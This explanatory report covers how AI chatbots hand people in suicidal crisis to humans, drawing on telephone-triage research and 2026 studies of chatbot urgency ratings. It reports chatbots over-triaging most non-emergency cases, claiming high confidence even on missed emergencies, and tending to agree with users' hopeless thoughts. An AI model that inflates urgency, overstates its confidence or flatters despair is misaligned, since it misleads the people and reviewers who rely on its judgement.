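# Handing off from an AI system to human professionals during a crisis

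## What a crisis handoff consists of

In a crisis handoff, an AI system passes a person in crisis, or information about that person, to a human who can act. The danger may be suicide, serious self-harm or violence against someone else. The system is usually a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Their makers did not build these chatbots as mental health services, but millions of people use them that way. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, puts the share among US adolescents at up to one in eight.

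Search engines have shown crisis line numbers for more than a decade. A chatbot differs because the person keeps talking to it, sometimes before, during and after the worst moments. Suicide prevention already has a similar role, the "gatekeeper". QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), a training scheme for the general public, teaches gatekeepers to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and point them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might be gatekeepers of this kind, as distinct from emergency services. Clinicians work under stricter terms than gatekeepers or chatbots. They accept an enforceable duty of care, with legal boundaries on when and how to involve the police, and chatbot makers have no settled equivalent.

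### The chain from disclosure to follow-up

A handoff has six steps, beginning with the user's disclosure. The user may write plainly of wanting to die, or may only mention feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people, both of which psychologists link to suicidal desire. Sometimes the user tells only the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

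The next step is detection. Companies commonly use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out messages about suicide or self-harm. The amount of text the classifier processes matters because a single message may look harmless when the whole conversation, or several conversations over a month, would not. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and that it had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

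A person or system then rates the urgency, a step called triage. Suicidal risk ranges from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, a plan, intent and preparation, to an attempt. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to place a person along this range. People move in both directions, occasionally within one conversation, so a rating can go out of date before the conversation ends. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history.

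The fourth step brings in a human. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) describes how this worked in ChatGPT's parental controls at launch. Automated detection flagged a teenager's exchange and sent it to specially trained reviewers, who read it and decided what happened next. The parents might then receive an alert.

The human then has to act. In this example, the reviewer has to send the alert in time, and the parent has to see it and respond. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the messages it had to read. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that outsiders do not know how long parental alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one when it should. Chakarian (2026) covered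 a report of such failures for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

The last step is follow-up, in which someone checks that the person reached help and is still safe. The company practices that Saltz and Leibowicz tabulate do not include this step.

A handoff fails if any step fails, so losses build up. Suppose that each of the five steps after disclosure works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all five work is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 people who disclosed a crisis would drop out. A better classifier would help only the people the classifier had missed.

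### Forms of handoff

Handoffs differ in how much they leave to the user. A referral leaves almost everything, because the chatbot only names a source of help and the user has to make contact. According to OpenAI's 2025 description, ChatGPT refers people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an international directory elsewhere. The crisis line doesn't know about the user until the user calls, and many users will not call. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some people avoid crisis lines because they fear involuntary psychiatric hospitalization.

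With features such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the user makes the effort of choosing a contact in advance, at a calmer time, and the company notifies that person if a crisis appears. OpenAI also alerts parents of teenagers with linked accounts in certain high-risk situations, including signs of potential self-harm, though the teenager has less say over who receives the alert. In both cases the recipient is usually not a professional and may not know what to do.

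In a warm transfer, the system connects the user directly to a human so that contact is not lost, and ideally passes along what the user has already said so that they don't have to start again. Clinicians call this a "warm handoff". Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which it worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research was on handoffs between human professionals in a clinic. It is not yet known whether a chatbot can do the same, and the user would still have to be willing to talk.

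Dispatching emergency services requires nothing from the user, not even consent. Police or paramedics go to the person, so somebody has to know the location. Crisis lines resort to this practice, also known as "active rescue", when they judge the danger to be imminent. It carries particular risks for minority groups who face more violence from police. It can also discourage disclosure, because a user who expects police to come may say nothing at all.

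The harm from a mistake increases along the same scale. An unnecessary referral briefly irritates the user, an unnecessary notice reveals something private to a friend or parent, and an unnecessary dispatch can end in a forced hospital stay.

### How many people are involved

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best available figures. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this figure includes implicit signs, so the two measure different things. A further 0.07% of weekly users showed possible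 signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI gave no figure for users who plan to harm others.

All of these are estimates of what people write, made with imperfect detection, and OpenAI warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. A person who shows signs of planning in text may or may not be in immediate danger. The audience has since grown to more than one billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 share still held, that would mean at least 1.5 million people a week.

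In a test described in the same announcement, OpenAI's newest model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were hard, and said the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. This test appears to be the source of ABC7 News's report that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, so that figure needs care.

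### What AI companies do now

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (June 2026) identifies six common types of response, ranging from crisis line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as "grounding", an exercise that turns a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings. It draws on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm.

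Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as they stood in February 2026. Nearly all offered crisis resources, and the differences lay in what else the user got:

- OpenAI combined referral with empathic replies and grounding exercises.
- Anthropic ran a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggers a banner with crisis resources, and used automated audits to reduce the model's tendency to agree with a user's hopeless thoughts.
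- Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.
- Meta supplied a classifier with its Llama models and left it to outside developers to switch on blocking or banners.
- xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, reportedly not every time.
- DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject.

Policy and behaviour did not always match. In an example Saltz and Leibowicz collected that same month, Gemini did much more than redirect when asked about self-harm, listing coping techniques as well as people to contact.

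Almost all crisis handoffs are referrals. Some companies had human reviewers for cases of imminent danger, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. When OpenAI's systems detected a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

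In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Recent models guided users towards human support much more often than the previous generation did, and almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Because the users were simulated, the test could not measure whether real people would have sought that support.

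Participants in the March workshop singled out the warm transfer as a core design problem that remains largely unsolved. Partnership on AI adds that some users would rather keep talking to the AI than to a human, a difficulty that better engineering will not remove. The organisation plans to release versions of its guidance on crisis responses from late 2026, with a final version in 2027, according to its *AI & Human Connection*.

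### Measuring accuracy

Every form of handoff depends on judging who is in crisis, and a few standard terms describe how good that judgement is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 conversations involve a true crisis, and a system flags 67 of the 1,000.

| | True crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

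The base rate is the share of all conversations that are true crises, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true crises that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of conversations without a crisis that the system does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged conversations that are true crises, here 18 of 67, or 27%. A reviewer would find about three false alarms for every real crisis, even though the system classifies 949 of the 1,000 conversations correctly. Crises make up much less than 2% of actual chatbot traffic, which lowers PPV further.

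Machine learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". OpenAI uses these terms in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, where it says that achieving useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. In the table, the two missed crises are under-triage and the 49 false alarms are over-triage. Real systems usually have more than two urgency grades, so they can flag a case and still under-triage it. For example, a system might flag a user who plans to attempt suicide tonight but give the case the same grade as those of users with passing thoughts of death.

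The table also depends on knowing which 20 crises are real, but nobody can say with any certainty who will attempt suicide. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over a couple of years. If "true crisis" meant a later death, nearly every flag would count as a false alarm, including many that led to badly needed help. A more workable definition is a state that a trained person, seeing the same conversation, would judge to need human attention now. This definition relies on expert judgement, and experts differ. When OpenAI had clinicians score model responses in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

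### Three design questions

Anyone who builds a handoff has to set an escalation threshold, which is the estimated risk at which a case moves towards a human decision. The threshold can differ by form of handoff, because one that is suitable for showing a crisis line number would be recklessly low for sending the police.

Reviewers, parents and friends can handle only so many false alarms. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff, not counting any calls. A contact who has had several needless alerts may not open the next one.

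It can also be unclear who is responsible when a handoff fails. A classifier may flag a message correctly, a reviewer may close the case too soon, and a parent may not see the alert until morning. The company chose the classifier, hired the reviewer and decided to rely on the parent, but someone else could also have acted at each step.

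## Judging urgency at a distance: the record of telephone triage

People who answer medical helplines already do much of what a crisis handoff requires. They judge from a conversation alone how soon a caller needs help, and pass the urgent cases to someone who can act. Most research on their accuracy concerns physical illness, and some of the most detailed comes from NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems.

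NHS 111 takes more than 50,000 calls a day. A call handler without medical training answers first and asks questions from a program called NHS Pathways. Handlers send about 24% of callers straight to emergency care, refer 8% to services such as a general practice, dentist or pharmacy, and advise 15% to look after themselves. About half of all callers go on to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls the patient back and judges the urgency again with different software. OpenAI's parental alerts are similar in that software flags a teenager's conversation and a trained reviewer then reads it.

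### What the second stage gains and loses

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the urgency ratings that call handlers and clinicians gave to the same 98,946 calls, made to three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. The researchers linked the ratings to hospital records and found that about 21% of the patients went to an emergency department or were admitted as inpatients in the 24 hours after the clinician's call.

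In the table, a patient counts as a true crisis if they went to hospital, and as flagged if their rating at a given stage was the named category or a more urgent one.

| | Handlers (first stage) | Clinicians (second stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, "care within 6 hours" | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for inpatient admission, "care within 6 hours" | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| PPV for emergency attendance, "care within 2 hours" | 21% | 46% |
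| PPV for inpatient admission, "care within 2 hours" | 9% | 18% |
| Specificity for emergency attendance, "care within 1 hour" | 65.4% | 97.7% |

Handlers placed 70,428 callers in the two-hour category or a more urgent one, and 14,616 of them went to an emergency department. Clinicians placed 19,984 callers at this level, of whom 9,188 went. The second stage therefore cut the urgent group by 72% and more than doubled the share who went, but the group included about 5,400 fewer people who went. Of all 18,769 emergency attendances, handlers had rated about 78% this urgently and clinicians about 49%.

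Many of those attendances were minor, and over two-thirds of the people who went to an emergency department went home afterwards. A harder test is the 3,003 patients in the sample whom emergency staff gave one of the two most urgent grades on arrival. Handlers had put 52.5% of these patients in the one-hour category, while clinicians had put only 23.2% in that category or the emergency category above it. Clinicians had rated 493 (16%) as able to wait longer than six hours, compared with 159 (5%) for handlers.

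The handlers' advantage comes partly from how many callers they rated urgent. They put about 37% of all callers in the one-hour category, so they would have caught many of the sickest by chance. The clinicians' specificity and PPV imply that they put only about 6% of callers in their top two categories, and that 6% included nearly a quarter of the sickest. Clinicians sorted patients better, but their threshold for urgency was so high that they put most of the sickest in lower categories.

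Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of these calls, raised it for 12% and left the rest unchanged. Clinicians downgraded 92% of the calls that handlers had put in the one-hour category, and moved 17% of them to self-care. But of the calls that handlers had rated as able to wait up to 24 hours, clinicians upgraded 9% to care within two hours or less. They most often upgraded calls about chest pain or breathlessness.

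The clinicians could correct those misses only because NHS 111 also passes on calls with low ratings. If a chatbot company sends its reviewers only cases rated above a high cut-off, they can discard false alarms but cannot catch a crisis that the software underrated. They may also discard true crises, as the clinicians did. Sexton and colleagues still concluded in 2025 that the clinicians' stage was essential and that the handlers' stage was too unselective to be used alone. By their definitions, clinicians had potentially under-triaged only 1.7% of all calls.

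### Variation between clinicians

In a 2023 analysis by Sexton and colleagues, 259 clinicians used the same software and their providers employed a similar mix of staff, but the clinicians' ratings varied widely. The middle half of the clinicians rated between 38% and 70% of their calls as urgent, which the study defined as needing care within six hours.

The researchers then adjusted for the patient's age, sex, symptoms and neighbourhood deprivation, for the provider and for the time of the call. A clinician near the top of the adjusted range still had 55 times the odds of choosing an urgent rating as one near the bottom. Odds are the chance of an urgent rating divided by the chance of a non-urgent one, so this is roughly the gap between a clinician who rates 88% of cases urgent and one who rates 12% urgent.

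Under-triage also depended heavily on who took the call. Among patients who entered hospital within a day, the odds that a clinician had rated the case as non-urgent differed about 16-fold across clinicians, and more than fivefold between two of the three providers. The odds were 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as in the afternoon, and 1.7 times as high in calls of under five minutes as in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Patients' characteristics mattered much less. Clinicians who had handled more calls with the software did no better. Some of the variation between clinicians may come from unrecorded differences between patients, but a team's average accuracy would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the particular person who picks up a case.

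### Real callers and test callers

In *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011) reviewed research on medical phone lines that operate when ordinary practices are closed. They counted a decision as unsafe if it underestimated the patient's need. On average, triage was safe in 97% of contacts with real, unselected callers and in 89% of contacts with real callers who had urgent problems. In the ten studies that used simulated patients with urgent problems, it was safe in an average of only 46% of calls, with results ranging from 9% to 100%.

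The 97% mainly reflects how few callers have an emergency. If three callers in a hundred had one, a nurse who told every caller to wait would be safe 97% of the time. The other two figures both concern urgent cases, so the gap between them needs a different explanation. Researchers fix the right answer to a scripted case in advance, so any departure from it is easy to see. Experts who review real calls often accept a range of decisions, and hindsight can bias them because many problems look less urgent afterwards. Huibers and colleagues considered the measurements in test calls more objective, but they trusted studies of real patients more because test callers present only a few cases, which may be unusually complex.

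In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had trained callers present seven scripted problems to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres in 357 calls. No centre noticed that the calls were tests. Staff chose the right urgency in 58% of calls, underestimated it in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

Six of the seven scripts formed pairs that differed in a single answer, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, a parent asked whether to give paracetamol to a five-year-old boy who had just vomited. In one version, the boy had also fallen and hit his head that afternoon, and needed to see a doctor that evening. Staff gave the right advice in 96% of calls about the boy who had not fallen and in 2% of calls about the boy who had. The percentages were the same for a pair of scripts about a nosebleed, with and without unexplained bruises.

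The staff rarely had the information they needed, because they asked on average only 21% of the questions that a panel of general practitioners (GPs) had agreed were obligatory. They usually advised care at home, which was the right advice for four of the seven scripts. Someone who gave that advice on every call without asking anything would have scored 57%, almost exactly what the staff scored, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of their judgement.

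More thorough questioning may reduce under-triage, but it has drawbacks. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, asked 24 physicians to rate 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish services. Nurses at one service had to follow a computerised decision tool, while GPs at the other worked without one.

| | Nurses with software | GPs | Other physicians |
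|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 3.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant over-triage | 9.1% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 4 min 44 s | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses may have under-triaged less often just because they sent more people to be seen. But they also seem to have gathered better information, since the raters found that nurses explored the patient's problem poorly in 20% of calls, against 30% for GPs. Graversen and colleagues could not tell whether the software, the training or the organisation made the difference. Pay also differed, with GPs earning a fee for each service and nurses an hourly wage. Only one physician rated each call, raters tended to judge colleagues from their own background more favourably, and the panel included no nurses.

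Other checks on routine calls give middling results. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies. In one, Dutch triage nurses judged urgency correctly for 69% of patients and too low for 19%. In the other, physicians agreed with Belgian telephone operators 71% of the time. Some of the paper's authors worked for companies that make online symptom checkers, and evidence of human error makes those products look better by comparison.

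### Mental health lines and crisis lines

The evidence on psychiatric calls is much thinner. Mehdi, Perrin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Decision-Making in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Crisis Calls*, describe a crisis line for children and young people in Berkshire, England. Panels of crisis clinicians read the notes of 22 consecutive calls and judged half of the decisions inappropriate. The main causes were that staff gathered too little information and had no clear structure for the call. After the service introduced a written call guide, panels judged 21 of the next 22 decisions appropriate. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the study covered few calls at a single service and the reviewers worked from notes. However, the causes match what Derkx and colleagues found in the Netherlands.

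Under 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026), counsellors on the US crisis line should ask everyone about suicide and assess immediate risk by considering desire, intent, capability and "buffers" (the things that hold a person back).

Researchers who have listened in on calls have often found that counsellors fall short of standards like this. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) covered 2,611 monitored calls to 14 US centres and found that the quality of help varied greatly between them. For RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, evaluators rated 241 calls at ten centres. The centres differed considerably in how often staff asked about current risk, past suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The share of callers at risk of suicide also ranged from 3% to 57%, although with about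 24 calls per centre, some of that spread is chance.

In a survey reported in *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, 26% of counsellors at a telephone emergency service said they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or asked only if the caller raised the subject. Their service did not require them to ask. Earlier research at services that did require it found that counsellors assessed risk in only 50% to 60% of cases.

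Waiting for callers to say that they are suicidal is risky. According to *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, crisis line workers often rely on this disclosure, yet some neuroscience research suggests that suicidal people may be less able to identify and describe what they feel.

It is harder to find out whether counsellors judge risk correctly once they have asked. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) analysed 491 reports on callers whom counsellors considered at imminent risk. Counsellors worked with the caller on staying safe in 76.4% of these calls and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6%. Because the reports cover only callers whom counsellors had identified, they cannot show how many callers at imminent risk were missed.

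Staff at a Chinese hotline rated 2,000 callers aged 12 to 25 as high risk, and researchers reached 1,656 of them during the following year. Of these, 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act, according to *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*. The callers the researchers could not reach had more often reported high suicidal intent, so the true share may be higher. The other 83% were not necessarily false alarms, since some may have been in real danger when they called and stayed alive partly because somebody answered.

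### What counts as a correct judgement

All these accuracy figures depend on a reference standard, the outcome or opinion that researchers treat as the truth. Hospital attendance is a convenient standard because hospitals record it, but it depends partly on the advice being tested. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, followed 3.6 million NHS 111 calls about adults. When NHS 111 sent an ambulance or told the caller to go to an emergency department, 69% attended within two days, compared with 10.5% when it advised self-care or primary care.

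This affects the comparison between handlers and clinicians, because the clinician spoke to the patient last and the researchers counted hospital visits from then on. Patients would often go to hospital if the clinician told them to, which made the clinician's rating look right. Those the clinician reassured would often stay at home, which made the handler's more urgent rating look wrong. This probably explains some of the difference between the PPVs of 21% and 46%.

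Patients who ignore advice show the opposite problem. Hospitals admitted about 39% of people who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had directed them elsewhere, and 38% of those it had sent there. Admission is a somewhat better standard than attendance, because a hospital doctor has to agree that the patient needs a bed. But a patient may have got worse after an accurate telephone assessment, and most of the inpatients in the 2025 study went home within a day.

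The NHS sample also includes only calls that handlers passed to a clinician. It lacks the 24% whom they sent directly to emergency care, where many of their correct urgent decisions would be. It also lacks most of those whom they told to look after themselves, where some of their worst misses would be. The 93.5% is therefore not the sensitivity of NHS 111 as a whole. In 2022, nearly 3.7 million callers, or almost 18%, hung up before speaking to anyone, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*.

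Even the urgency rating in the record may be wrong. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, listened to Dutch calls about possible strokes. In about 20% of them, the nurse had overruled the software without entering the new urgency. For example, a nurse might promise an immediate ambulance while the system still rated the patient as able to wait three hours.

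Diagnosis is a stronger standard for judging triage than attendance. In *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024) compared the urgency assigned to Dutch calls about breathlessness or chest discomfort with patients' diagnoses over the next 30 days. Staff assigned a high urgency to 68% of patients with a life-threatening condition and to about half of those without one. The researchers could obtain diagnoses for only 36% of callers, mainly because many GPs declined to take part.

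Another approach is to have a second doctor judge the same patient in person. In *Triage through telemedicine in paediatric emergency care*, a remote doctor and an on-site doctor each rated the urgency of 227 children. They agreed exactly on 67.8% of the children, and the remote doctor rated 10.1% as less urgent and 22.0% as more urgent than the on-site doctor did. With this method, advice can't distort the results by changing the patient's outcome, but the method assumes the on-site doctor is always right.

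A narrow definition of error can make a telephone triage service look safe. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, put potential under-triage at 0.04% of 937,056 calls to a Copenhagen helpline. They counted a case only if the patient was given no visit or appointment, called for an ambulance within two hours and then entered hospital. This left out patients who waited longer, went through their own doctor or died at home. The researchers also excluded psychiatric calls.

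### What carries over to text chat

Of these lessons, the need to ask questions applies most directly to chatbots. A chatbot that waits for a plain statement of intent will miss people, just as the Dutch staff missed the head injury. People also play down what is wrong with them. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues describe a man with severe abdominal pain who suggested that he was constipated or had eaten too much, but had a gallstone. A user who writes "I'm probably just tired" may be doing the same.

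Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, reviewed 62 studies, most of which used interviews or other qualitative methods. They found that when queues grew, operators spoke faster and more mechanically, and sometimes decided on little information. Reviewers with a backlog of flagged conversations are likely to face the same temptation to rush a decision. They would probably also differ from one another, as the NHS clinicians did despite sharing a protocol.

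The percentages do not carry over to chatbots. They come mainly from calls about problems such as fever and chest pain, made by people who wanted someone to judge how urgent their problem was. A chatbot user may have come for company or homework help and may not want an assessment. True emergencies are also far rarer in chatbot traffic than among these NHS patients, about one in five of whom went to hospital within a day. A chatbot with the same sensitivity and specificity would therefore have a much lower PPV.

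Someone reading text also cannot hear crying, slurred speech or laboured breathing. Call handlers who can hear these signs do not always act on them. In one of the Copenhagen recordings, an elderly woman with severe abdominal pain was audibly struggling to breathe, and the call handler told her to take paracetamol and lie down. A chat at least leaves an exact record, so a reviewer can reread a sentence that a telephone nurse would have had to catch the first time.

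The two systems differ most in the second stage. An NHS clinician can ask the patient whatever the handler left out, whereas the reviewer behind ChatGPT's parental alerts reads what the teenager has already written. Some of the clinicians' better selectivity presumably came from new answers, which a reviewer who only reads will not get. To gain the same benefit, a company would have to let the reviewer ask the user questions, directly or through the chatbot.

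## Judging urgency by machine: how well chatbots detect and rate a crisis

In 2026 several research groups tested how well chatbots notice that a person is in danger and rate how soon that person needs help, two jobs that telephone triage staff do. Chatbots recognise most emergencies when given all the facts. They are much worse at rating less urgent cases, and some miss danger that emerges gradually over a conversation.

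### Rating written psychiatric cases

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots from eight companies on 112 short case descriptions, or vignettes. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk of suicide. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into a message from the person it described or, in about a quarter of cases, from someone else, such as a relative. Each chatbot chose one of the four levels of urgency for each message.

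| Correct level | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%, a range that is wide partly because the test contained only 28 different emergencies. In their explanations, the chatbots often described the person as severely deteriorated or no longer able to keep themselves safe, but justified the lower rating by noting that the person was not actively suicidal or violent.

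Of the chatbots' 786 wrong ratings, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent, usually by one level. The chatbots rated only 19.6% of the intermediate cases correctly, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and four chatbots got none of them right.

This caution makes an emergency rating less informative. The chatbots gave that rating to about 390 true emergencies, but also to about 200 cases that could have waited a day or two. At least a third of the people they would have sent for immediate assessment did not need it that soon. Emergencies made up a quarter of this test but are rarer in ordinary chatbot use, where a larger share of emergency ratings would therefore be false alarms.

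A reviewer could not use the chatbots' stated confidence to find the mistakes. The chatbots described their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

The chatbots seem to have been fairly good at telling which cases were more urgent, but to have set the boundaries between urgency levels in the wrong places. They ranked the vignettes similarly, and those that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a correction for each chatbot from its answers to one set of messages, then applied it to a second set about the same vignettes. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots still caught as many emergencies. A company might therefore reduce over-triage without retraining its model, although the correction has not yet been shown to work on new cases.

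The pattern held when the instructions asked only for a sentence of advice on what to do next, rather than a triage rating. The chatbots caught 96.2% of emergencies and still over-triaged far more often than they under-triaged. Two of the researchers are Microsoft employees and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft makes the Copilot chatbot, which was not in the test.

Chatbots did not always show the same caution in other tests. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), three chatbots each gave 90 responses, and all three rated urgency too low more often than too high. ChatGPT rated it too low in 10.0% of its responses, Gemini in 15.6%, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 22.2%.

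### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A much higher error rate has had more publicity. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days and reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Nature Medicine, 2026).

A study of ChatGPT Health used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions, with and without test results. Varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the problem, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care produced 960 prompts. Only four of the 60 versions were unambiguous emergencies, and these covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 33 of 64 responses to these emergencies, ChatGPT Health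 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. In a further test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it underestimated the urgency in none of 128 responses.

None of the emergencies used to calculate the 52% was psychiatric. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists results for two psychiatric scenarios that each had a single correct rating (passive suicidal thoughts and a first episode of psychosis). Both called for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 1 of 64 responses.

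According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The share of answers that rated the four emergency vignettes below emergency level changed a great deal.

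| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Below emergency level |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

In the 50% group, every answer that counted as a miss advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day category, so the two AI models that scored the answers put this advice under "24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom came back. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. A real patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message.

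The replication also has weaknesses. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested other models. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation improved the models' performance. They dropped that general claim when patient-style messages with free-text answers scored slightly lower overall than the original prompts (78.7% against 81.8%). They also could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

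The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and it is not direct evidence about psychiatric emergencies. But the replication does not show that the product is safe. All six models usually rated one of the asthma vignettes below emergency level in every format, although a physician who checked the work doubted that it was necessarily an emergency.

The more important result for crisis handoff concerns a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again with and without medical test results, making 14 vignettes. In the supplement, they report that the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses and never appeared for 10 of the vignettes. One patient had a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms,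 but in none of 16 when it also gave normal blood results, which did not make him any safer. ChatGPT Health still told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a rating the researchers accepted as adequate.

Ramaswamy and colleagues described the banner as inverted relative to risk because it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. The counts support that claim only weakly. By the supplement's grouping, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about patients with a method in mind and in 23 of 96 about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and in each group all the banners came from a single scenario. The evidence that the banner was erratic is much stronger. The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues does not weaken that evidence, because it tested models without the product's banner.

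### Danger that emerges over a conversation

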